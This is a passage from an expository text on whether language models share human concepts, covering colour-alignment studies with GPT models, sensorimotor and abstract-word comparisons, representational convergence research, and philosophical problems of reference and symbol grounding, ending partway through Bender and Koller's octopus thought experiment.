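Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, found a similar benefit of size in real-world data. They asked whether a child could in principle learn which words go with which objects without being told any object's name. Foxes, rabbits and grass tend to occur together both in what people say and see, so the relations among the words may resemble the relations among the things closely enough to show which word goes with which thing.

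To test this, Roads and Love built one system of concepts from text, another from photographs and a third from sound recordings. For a given pairing of the items in two systems, they arranged both matrices so that paired items were in the same positions, then correlated the matrices. They called the result the alignment correlation. If the idea is right, pairings that match more items correctly should have higher alignment correlations.

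With only 10 concepts, the accuracy of a pairing between text and photographs was barely related to its alignment correlation, with a correlation of 0.16 between the two. This rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. In small systems, there was often a wrong pairing with a higher alignment correlation than the right one.

The results show that the relations contain enough information to guide a learner, but not that children use it. Roads and Love scored samples of pairings whose accuracy they already knew, rather than searching for the best pairing. Most of their analysis of photographs also relied on human annotations, so people had already done some of the work of recognising objects.

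For colours, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the pairing Γ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the distance between items i and j in one matrix, and D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in the other. Γ_ik is the weight that the pairing gives to matching i with k, and the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. A difference between two distances therefore adds to the total only to the extent that Γ matches i with k and j with l. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the calculation Ana made for the temperature words, except that the sum counts each pair twice, which doubles every total.

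The method also allows weights between 0 and 1, so a computer can start from a rough guess and improve it by small changes. The search can get stuck at a pairing that no small change would improve, even though a very different pairing would fit better. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran the search 200 times for each comparison and kept the result with the best fit. They looked at the labels only after that, to count how many colours the method had matched with themselves.

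### Matching people's colours with other people's

Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with colour blindness, mostly red-green. Each person rated at most 162 pairs from a set of 93 colours. This was too few to build a reliable matrix for one person, so the researchers compared groups of 128 people.

They first matched groups of people with typical colour vision against each other. Over 20 random draws, the method matched a colour to its exact counterpart 51% of the time on average. The right colour was among the three most heavily weighted candidates 83% of the time and among the top five 94%. Chance alone would give about 1%, 3% and 5%. When the method missed, it was usually close, and a perfect match was unlikely because many of the 93 colours have near neighbours.

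Groups of colour-blind people matched each other at least as well, at 57% for exact matches. But when the researchers matched a colour-blind group with a typical one, the average fell to 3.8%. The clearest difference was that colour-blind participants judged reds and greens to be much closer together. In one comparison between a colour-blind group and a typical one, the two matrices still correlated at 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical groups.

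The result for colour-blind people also shows that a failure to match is weak evidence that two speakers do not share a concept, since colour-blind people use "red" well enough for others to understand them. Matching is a much harder test than conversation, because the method must identify each of 93 shades by its distances from the other 92.

Kawakita and colleagues treat the match among people with typical vision as necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same colour experiences.

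### Matching people's colours with a language model's

An earlier paper from the same group, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), applied the method to 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers asked each model to rate the same 93 colours in pairs five times and averaged the answers. They then compared the models with all 426 people with typical colour vision.

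For comparison, they also used two standard systems of colour coordinates. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. Engineers designed LAB so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Neither system contains any information about language, so a model's result means little if it is no better than theirs.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched exactly |
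|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | | 1.08% |

GPT-4 and LAB correlate almost equally well with people, but the method matched 85 of the 93 colours using GPT-4's ratings and four using LAB's. A correlation depends mostly on the broad layout of the colours. The great majority of the 4,278 pairs consist of two quite different colours, such as a red and a blue, and almost any sensible system will put those further apart than two reds. Agreement with people about these pairs is enough for a high correlation.

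Matching individual shades also depends on the small distances. Suppose LAB puts one red a little too close to orange and another a little too far from it. The correlation will barely change, but the best-fitting pairing may swap the two reds. Roads and Love found that swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the alignment correlation by only 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%.

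Counting exact matches has its own flaw, because it treats a near miss as a complete failure. GPT-3.5 scored only 11.8%, but many of its colours were matched with similar ones, so the score understates how much of the human structure its ratings had. LAB's wrong matches were not between similar colours, so its distances did not identify even the right region of colours.

GPT-4's 91.4% and the 51% that groups of people reached with each other are based on different amounts of data, so the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another. A group of 128 people supplied at most about five ratings for each pair of colours, whereas all 426 together supplied up to about sixteen. Averaging more ratings removes more noise, which made the matrix from all 426 easier to match. A fair comparison would use groups of the same size throughout.

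#### What the hex codes mean for the result

In the main test, the researchers gave the models each colour as a hex code, a string of six characters that specifies its amounts of red, green and blue light. For example, FF0000 is pure red, and FF6347 is a shade that web designers call "tomato". People saw patches of colour, whereas the models received only these exact physical descriptions.

The matching method never used these codes, but the models did, so a model could simply have calculated how far apart two codes were. Kawakita and colleagues included RGB and LAB partly to check this possibility. Calculating distances in either system gave nearly chance results, so GPT-4 must have done something that fitted human judgements better. It may have learned from text which names and descriptions go with which codes, and how people compare the colours they describe.

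Even so, the test provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 would recognise a red thing. It shows that the model could turn a physical description of a colour into the kind of judgement people make when they see it. Ben can also look at a tomato and say what colour it is. The researchers obtained a similar result, with a slightly lower matching rate, when they gave the actual patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. This makes it less likely that the match depended on a peculiarity of the codes.

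It is also hard to tell how much of GPT-4's success came from text. OpenAI had also trained it on images, and the two models differed in many other ways, so the gap between their results does not show how much the images mattered. The researchers add that the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models had probably learned mostly from English, which may have helped the models agree with the participants.

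### Words for the senses and the body

Colours suit this kind of test unusually well because people can compare any two of them in the same way, whereas it is harder to say how different a flower is from freedom. For larger vocabularies, researchers have often asked people and models to rate each word on several scales instead, such as how pleasant it is or how strongly people experience it through smell. They then correlate people's ratings with the models' on each scale. The words in these studies are already matched by label, so the results are more like the correlations for colours than the matching rates.

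*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two collections with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models agreed with people most on scales that have little to do with the senses or the body, less on sensory scales, and least on scales for movement. Models that had learned from images agreed better with people on scales related to vision.

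In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a 2023 preprint of the work, Xu, Peng and colleagues report figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that Kawakita and colleagues tested. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 on scales for emotion, imagery and similar qualities, and 0.57 on the sensory and motor scales. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 0.64 and 0.35. Both models correlated above 0.90 with people on how good or bad a word's meaning is. But on how much people experience things through actions of the foot or leg, the correlation was only 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

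Although the average figures don't show it, a single run of GPT-4 agreed with one person about as well as two people agreed with each other on vision, touch, taste and inner bodily sensation. It agreed less well than that on hearing, smell and most of the movement scales. So the division between sensory and other concepts was already less sharp for GPT-4 than the median suggests.

Learning from images may explain some of this improvement. The correlation with people on the vision scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, and in general the scales most closely related to vision improved most. This is what we would expect if images had helped, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. A 2025 study by Du and colleagues found that training on images as well as text can make a model's concepts of objects more like people's, according to *Large language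 models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026).

Models can still learn a good deal of conceptual structure from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the internal states that models produced when inferring concepts from context. The relations among these states predicted human judgements and resembled patterns of activity in the human brain. This is compatible with the gap that Xu and colleagues found, because a model can capture much of how concepts are organised and still misjudge which ones people associate with their feet.

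Developers may also be able to narrow the gap without giving a model a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human sensorimotor ratings substantially improved a model's answers. Such training would make the ratings a poorer test, since a model could learn to predict them without using the words any more as people do. Ana would have the same difficulty if Ben had studied her answers before she questioned him.

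### Abstract words

The newest and broadest comparison suggests that abstract words are no easier for a model than concrete ones, at least in its first associations, even though people can't see or touch something like justice either. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave each model an abstract word and asked for the properties, situations or associations that it brought to mind, using instructions from earlier experiments with people.

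The researchers sorted the answers into categories, rather than building dissimilarity matrices, and calculated each category's share of the answers for each word. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a concert and a feeling of awe, drawing on the senses and emotion. The researchers then tested whether people and models drew on the same categories for the same words.

In one experiment, with 293 nouns, the best model had an average correlation of about 0.37 with people, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In the other, with 236 words and different categories, the best models reached about 0.33 and people 0.91. In the 293-noun experiment, the models gave more answers based on word associations than people did and fewer about emotions and other inner states. Models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled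 people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The human figures compare the averages of two groups, so they do not show that any two people would list nearly the same things for "justice". But the models' answers were also averaged, over ten runs, so noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers used another model to sort the answers into categories. As a check, they sorted three models' answers by hand, and the results were almost the same.

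It is less clear how much we can learn about shared concepts from the gap. A person's associations with "justice" belong mainly to her conception of it, and people with different conceptions can share a concept. The result would be more serious if the models also failed to connect justice with morality or to classify grief as an emotion.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality, colour and touch. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. The models therefore had much of the information missing from their lists. They gave it when asked directly, but used it differently from people when answering freely. In this they resembled the blind participants who knew that bananas are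 yellow but did not use colour to sort fruit.

### Emotion, animacy and social meaning

Hong and colleagues looked for shared meaning in the brains of people who had understood the same story. They recorded the brain activity of a Mandarin speaker telling eight stories, and then of 22 people listening to recordings of the stories. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales, such as space, emotion, socialness and animacy (how strongly a word suggests a living thing).

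The researchers used the ratings to estimate which parts of the speaker's brain activity corresponded to each scale, then used those estimates to predict the listeners' activity. They also accounted for the sound of the speech. Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as people's ratings did, and both did better than random ratings.

But when Hong and colleagues built dissimilarity matrices for the ten scales themselves, they found differences that the overall result did not show. Space differed most from the other scales in people's ratings, while animacy did in the models' ratings. Across the brain analyses, people and models differed most over animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models were generally closer to people, though not on emotion. As with GPT-4 and LAB, two systems could score about equally well on an overall measure but differ in their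 internal relations.

The result for emotion and Xu and colleagues' finding that models agree closely with people about how good or bad a word's meaning is can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Hong and colleagues' emotion scale also ran from very negative to very positive, but they compared how the ratings related to activity in the speaker's and listeners' brains. A model could rate "grief" much as people do and still differ from them on that measure, or fail to mention sadness when asked what a related word brings to mind.

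Models therefore seem to match people well on how pleasant things are, and GPT-4 also matched them well on the finer relations among colours. Models match people less well on bodily movement and on the role of feelings in people's associations with abstract words. Most of the models in the studies of colour, movement and brain activity are no longer recent, so those gaps may have narrowed. The gap in free associations is harder to explain by the age of the models, because Chlapanis and colleagues found it in models released in 2026.

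## When a match of relations leaves the meaning open

Only one pairing fitted Ana's four temperature words well, partly because she had spaced them unevenly, at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Suppose she had put "icy", "cold", "warm" and "hot" at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other speaker had spaced W, X, Y and Z the same way. Pairing the words in order gives a mismatch of 0, but so does pairing them in reverse, with W as "hot" and Z as "icy", because reversing the line leaves every distance between words unchanged. Ana would have a perfect match and still not know whether W meant "icy" or "hot".

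A rearrangement that leaves every distance unchanged is called a symmetry. More questions about distances would not help Ana, since every answer would fit both pairings. She needs an anchor, a pair of words that she knows, independently of the distances, to correspond. If she sees the speaker put his hand into a bucket of ice and say "W", she can pair W with "icy" and rule out the reversed pairing. She then also knows what X, Y and Z mean, although she has never heard him apply them to anything.

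### What an anchor adds

How much an anchor helps depends on which item it fixes. With five words evenly spaced along a line, an anchor for the middle one would be useless, because the middle word keeps its place when the order reverses. Six hues evenly spaced around a circle can be matched to themselves perfectly in twelve ways, because the circle can be turned to any of six positions, either way up. An anchor for red leaves two of these matches. A second anchor leaves only one, unless it is for the hue opposite red, which has the same place in both remaining matches.

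Two items can also look interchangeable when they aren't, because a true symmetry has to preserve every distance in the set. Goldstone and Rogosky built a set of five points in which two had the same four distances to the others, but in a different order. Their program still told the two apart every time, because the distances among the remaining points were different.

Anchors are useful even where there is no symmetry, because people's judgements are noisy. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations with fifteen points, the program paired 31% of the points correctly from relations alone. When the researchers gave it one correct pair at the start, accuracy rose far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the anchor had helped only with that pair. Each correct pairing made others easier to find. Relations alone did better than independent evidence alone, and combining them did best.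 So a tester who can connect even a few of a model's words to things should learn a good deal about the rest.

### Whether human colours have a symmetry

If swapping red and green left every relation among colours unchanged, a speaker who had swapped the two words might match Ana perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* collects reasons to think that other people would notice such simple swaps. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone whose blues and yellows were swapped would judge the most vivid "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid "yellow". MacLaury's *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument* (1999) relies on similar differences in lightness. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so someone whose hues were all swapped with their opposites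 could not tell apart some shades that other people can.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three exchanges that avoid the problem of the light yellows. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. But they run into other irregularities. For example, a pale bluish red looks like a different colour, pink, whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one.

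The colour-matching results support the same conclusion. If groups of people had matched each other about as well with reds and greens swapped, the method should sometimes have produced that swap. Instead, most of its mistakes were between similar shades.

*Inverted Qualia* reports that the philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that any possible range of colours must be asymmetrical. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that many more complex rearrangements remain possible, and that the asymmetries depend on how human eyes and brains happen to work, so other possible creatures might lack them. The second point doesn't matter when comparing a model with people, because if human colours have no symmetry, a system can match them perfectly in only one way.

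Even a unique match doesn't show what either system is about. Suppose four stations on a railway line stand at 0, 1, 4 and 6 kilometres. Ana's original temperature words would match them perfectly, and in only one way, but "icy" does not mean the first station. Ana can use the uneven spacing to work out which item goes with which, but she must first know that both systems are about temperature.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar criticism of the colour-matching studies, which *New Scientist* had described as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. If only red looked different to Ben, its relations to his other colours would change, but if all his colours looked different, the relations between them could stay the same. Allen also points out that language models can produce colour similarities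 that match people's, and that this does not mean the models consciously experience colour. The researchers who ran the studies claimed only that a match was necessary for sharing experiences. The example of the railway stations shows that matching relations can leave reference open too.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things rather than the nature of the things. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His objection rests on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003), that you can find relations with any structure you like in any collection with the right number of members.

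Any four things stand in some relation that arranges them in a line. For a tomato, a shoe, the Moon and Ben's bicycle, we can define "precedes" by stipulating that the tomato precedes the shoe, the shoe precedes the Moon, and the Moon precedes the bicycle. So if someone claims that four things stand in some such relation, we learn only that there are four of them. Claiming that some relation or other among a model's internal states has the structure of 93 human colours is empty in the same way, because some relation among 93 grains of rice has that structure too.

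The usual reply restricts which relations count. Researchers name a relation in advance, such as the distance between two vectors, and then measure whether it has the human structure, which it could easily lack. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) makes this reply on behalf of language models. It adds that a structural match can help give a system's states their content if the relations affect what the system does. For example, a model might answer that orange is more like red than like blue because its vectors for orange and red lie close together. A relation that Ana invents by writing a list has no such effect on the model's answers.

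Philosophers of science disagree about how to justify the restriction. *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (Yudell 2010) discusses a proposal to allow any relation but strengthen the claims with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", and argues that the proposal still needs the restriction. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson 2017) reports that critics often complain that answers to Newman abandon the spirit of the view they were meant to save. That complaint matters to someone who holds that we can know only structure, but Ana doesn't hold this, so she can use anything she can observe.

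*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of what Russell would allow us to know. We might know only how many things there are, or we might know the pattern of their relations without knowing which things they are, which is still substantial knowledge. A successful match between a model and people gives us the second kind. Newman's objection therefore does not make the colour results trivial, but because of it, testers must say which relations they compared and why they chose them.

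### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even the truth of every sentence would not fix what the words refer to. If he is right, Ana can't identify the things Ben's words refer to just by finding out which of his sentences are true.

Imagine a world with two objects, a tomato named Tim and a lime named Liz. "Tim is red" is true and "Liz is red" is false. Now reinterpret the language so that "Tim" refers to the lime, "Liz" to the tomato, "red" to limes and "green" to tomatoes. "Tim is red" is still true, because it now means that the lime is a lime, and "Liz is red" is still false. The same trick works in general. Let π be any rule that exchanges the objects in the world among themselves. If a name referred to r, let it now refer to π(r), and if a predicate applied to the set E, let it now apply to π(E). Then

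r is in E if and only if π(r) is in π(E)

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations and for complex sentences. No symmetry is required, because the names and the predicates move together. In Putnam's own example, "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation, even though "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

One might answer that "red" refers to whatever normally causes people to say "red". Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, in which the word "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as any other. David Lewis answered in 1984 that, on this proposal, causes themselves settle what words refer to, whatever anyone says about them. Lewis also thought that some groups of things are better candidates for reference than others. Red things have something in common, whereas the things "red" would apply to after most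 exchanges are a jumble. He thus restricts what words can refer to, much as Newman's critics restrict which relations count.

Lewis's view seems more convincing for Ana's purposes. When she asks Ben for something red, he picks up a tomato, and anyone who thinks his word "red" refers to limes has to explain why he does that. Putnam's argument still shows that someone who knew only which sentences Ben accepts, and nothing about what prompts him to accept them or what he does, could not work out what his words refer to.

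### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine doubted that watching a speaker point and act would settle what a word refers to either. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, which he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the linguist cannot point to a rabbit without also pointing to the parts attached to it and to a brief stage in its life. "Gavagai" might refer to any of these.

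The linguist could point to the ears and then to the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But he must first translate the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who means rabbit parts will also say yes. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still differ on what "gavagai" refers to, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

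The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that such translations face problems when words combine. Suppose speakers will call something a "white gavagai" only if the whole rabbit is white. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, they should also use the phrase for a brown rabbit's white foot. A defender of the odd translation can adjust "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but will then need similar adjustments for many other words. Evans thought we should prefer the theory that explains the pattern simply.

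An anchor is therefore less reliable than it seemed in the bucket of ice example, because two people can attend to the same scene and pick out different things in it. Shared habits help people pick out the same thing. Ellen Markman and other psychologists have found, for example, that young children tend to assume a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it. A tester can't assume that a model has the same habit, although a model trained on human writing has learned from many sentences in which people count rabbits.

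If speakers share a concept whenever their reference and use are close enough for them to understand each other, Quine's alternatives should not trouble us much. Someone who meant rabbit parts but spoke and acted exactly like everyone else would never cause a misunderstanding. Alternatives such as "white animal" or "food" could cause misunderstandings, but more observations would rule them out.

### Interpreting words and beliefs together

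The American philosopher Donald Davidson took up Quine's problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). An interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time. If Ben calls a brown tomato "red", he may have misjudged the tomato, or he may use "red" for brown things too. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which we interpret speakers so that we count most of their beliefs as true. If we take "red" to cover brown, Ben is right about this tomato but wrong every time he denies that chocolate is red. It is more charitable overall to suppose that he means red and made one mistake.

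Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, preferred to credit speakers with the beliefs that would be reasonable given their evidence, even if those beliefs are false. If the light was bad, Ben's mistake about the tomato is what we should expect. Lewis also required that a person's beliefs and desires make sense of their actions. This gives Ana more evidence to use, because an interpretation must explain which tomatoes Ben picks up as well as what he says about them.

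These constraints rule out most of the strange interpretations, though perhaps not all. Davidson accepted that several might remain. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature.

Charity is harder to apply to a language model because we use it to choose among interpretations of a speaker who has beliefs, and people dispute whether a model has any. We can almost always find some charitable reading of a fluent system's output, so finding one is weak evidence.

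### The problem of holism

These arguments concern how relations might fail to settle a meaning. Holism raises the opposite worry, that so many relations help fix a concept's meaning that any difference in belief would stop two speakers from sharing it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, whom Goldstone and Rogosky quote, argued in 1992 that if holism were true, no more than one of us would ever have thoughts about red. Fodor also rejected the reply that speakers need only have similar concepts, because we would still have to say what makes the beliefs around those concepts the same.

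The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that neural networks could solve this problem. He treated a concept as a position in a space whose dimensions are the activity levels of a network's units, so that similar concepts are close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within one space. Two people's brains, or two networks of different sizes, have different units, so we would need a way to tell which dimensions correspond, and this raises the same problem of identity that we had with concepts.

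The philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare networks without matching their dimensions. They gave the same inputs to two networks, measured the distances between the resulting states within each network, and correlated the two sets of distances. Suppose a network with two units represents red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 4) and blue at (9, 12), and a network with one unit represents them at 2, 7 and 17. The positions differ, but in both networks red is 5 from orange and 15 from blue, and orange is 10 from blue. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks of different sizes to sort colours, with the inputs coded in different ways, and found that the networks' internal distances were similar.

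Churchland adopted this measure as his answer in 1998, and Fodor and Lepore rejected it the following year. It seems to answer the objection about dimensions, since comparing distances doesn't require shared beliefs. But it doesn't determine what the networks represent. Laakso and Cottrell knew that both networks were responding to colours because they had chosen the inputs, which served as anchors. Without those anchors, the one-unit network could just as well have represented something other than colour.

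### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Laakso and Cottrell's networks were small and had learned the same task. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when they have learned from quite different data. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, this happens because the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, a language model and a vision model should come to represent the same things as alike, although one has processed only text and the other only images.

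In the main test, researchers take 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They put each picture through a vision model and its caption through a language model, then compare the relations among the pictures with the relations among the captions. They already know which caption goes with which picture, so they do not have to work out the pairing. More capable language models scored higher, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can score higher by chance.

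When vectors are long and items are few, even unrelated sets of vectors score above zero on many measures. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of values in each vector and n is the number of items.

The depth of the models can also raise the similarity score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 30 layers each allow 900, and the best of 900 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100. This is a milder form of Newman's problem, since someone who can choose among many relations after seeing the results is more likely to find one that fits.

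Gröger and colleagues corrected for both as follows:

1. They shuffled the captions, so that captions no longer went with their own pictures, and calculated the best score across all pairs of layers again.
2. They repeated this many times to see what scores chance alone would produce.
3. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded.
4. They converted the real score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or into 0 if it was below the threshold.

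With a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for example, the calibrated score would be 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with language models from 2022 and 2023. On a standard measure of global similarity, which takes account of the relations among all the items at once, the correlation between a language model's capability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. To measure local similarity, the researchers listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counted how many appeared on both lists, which by chance would be about 1%. The correlation between this measure and capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis,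 that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (July 2026), Hu, Niu and Varma used the same calibration to compare 23 language models from six families with each other. They measured how a word's vector moved when a prompt drew attention to, for example, the feelings the word evokes rather than the word alone. The relations among these movements in one model helped predict movements in another for words held out of the calculation. They also found strong global similarity between models at corresponding depths. This does not contradict the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who compared text with images. Similarity between models that were all trained on text is less surprising.

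In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, challenged the conclusion that only local similarity survives. They argued that Gröger and colleagues' global measures differed from the local one in two ways, because they covered more than local relations and also depended on the sizes of the distances. To build a global measure that didn't depend on those sizes, they linked all 1,024 items into a single network for each model, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with capability.

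They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the local and global scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. Stricter settings were bound to lower the scores, but they also weakened the tendency of more capable models to agree more. The evidence that models share distances is therefore poor both locally and globally. The case for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure partly repeats the local one.

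Results also depend on what researchers count as a concept. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped the states that models produced while processing ordinary sentences, then compared the groupings across models. Agreement was strong between Qwen models of different sizes but weak between models from different families. Their method also revealed differences that a common global measure hid.

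### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Two models may agree because both have learned how people group things, or because they learned from similar text by similar methods and picked up the same peculiarities. The second has already happened with abstract words, where models from different companies gave associations that were more like one another's than like people's.

None of these four convergence studies directly compares a model's similarities with people's judgements. People did write the captions, and agreement between a vision model and a language model suggests that both have picked up real regularities in what people photograph and describe. But people might still divide up the same pictures differently from the models. To find out, researchers have to use people's judgements as one of the two systems they compare, as the colour studies did, and correct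 for chance in the same way.

Even then, they would need anchors wherever the relations allow more than one pairing. If every model had reversed an evenly spaced scale from "icy" to "hot", the models would still match each other and Ana perfectly. She would discover the reversal only by finding out which water they called "icy".

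## Connecting words to the world and to action

Ana can find out which water Ben calls "icy" by putting two buckets in front of him. She cannot do this with a system that only receives and produces text. If she describes the buckets, the system will respond to her description, which won't show her how its own words relate to water. Grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to things outside language. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) says the most commonly accepted view is that models trained only on text lack grounding, but it also cites philosophers who disagree.

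### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of shapes and finds only more shapes to look up. Harnad called this a merry-go-round because the definitions never connect the words to actual things, such as a horse or a tomato.

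It matters that this is the learner's first language, because a learner without any language has no words to connect the Chinese ones to. An English speaker might work out much of the dictionary from how its entries refer to one another, much as unsupervised matching pairs two sets of colours. She could connect the Chinese words to English words, which already refer to things for her.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. An early example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968. It could follow instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world, but only because Winograd had written the rules that linked "red" and "block" to the simulated objects. Training shapes a language model's vectors to reflect how people use words, so nobody assigns meanings to them in this way. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*,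 Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a similar problem still arises. If the vectors for "red" and "orange" are close together because the words occur in similar sentences, that closeness is only a relation between words.

People use "grounding" for at least five things, which is part of the difficulty. Referential grounding connects a state to something in the world, such as a tomato. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations used in perceiving or moving, and relational grounding connects it to the representations of other words. Speakers achieve communicative grounding when they adjust to one another until they understand each other. Epistemic grounding links a state to a body of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem concerns referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, but thinks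 they have not solved it.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's point to language models. By "form" they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to convey. For example, "Open the window!" goes with wanting the listener to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from the expression. Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot learn to do this if its training data contain only expressions.

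Their best-known illustration is a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. A may not notice while they exchange small talk, because the replies need only sound natural.
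4. A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot follow them. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A takes this as a sincere comment.
5. A bear chases A, who picks up some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help her.

The octopus cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects or carry out an instruction that involves one, because nothing in the story has ever connected the word with the fruit. But the claim that it would fail to advise A about the bear is a prediction about what text it could produce. In December 2019 Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much more sensible advice about bears. Bender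 and Koller had argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They did not allow for a system that learns patterns general enough to reply usefully to new messages. Their claim about the coconut does not depend on this prediction.

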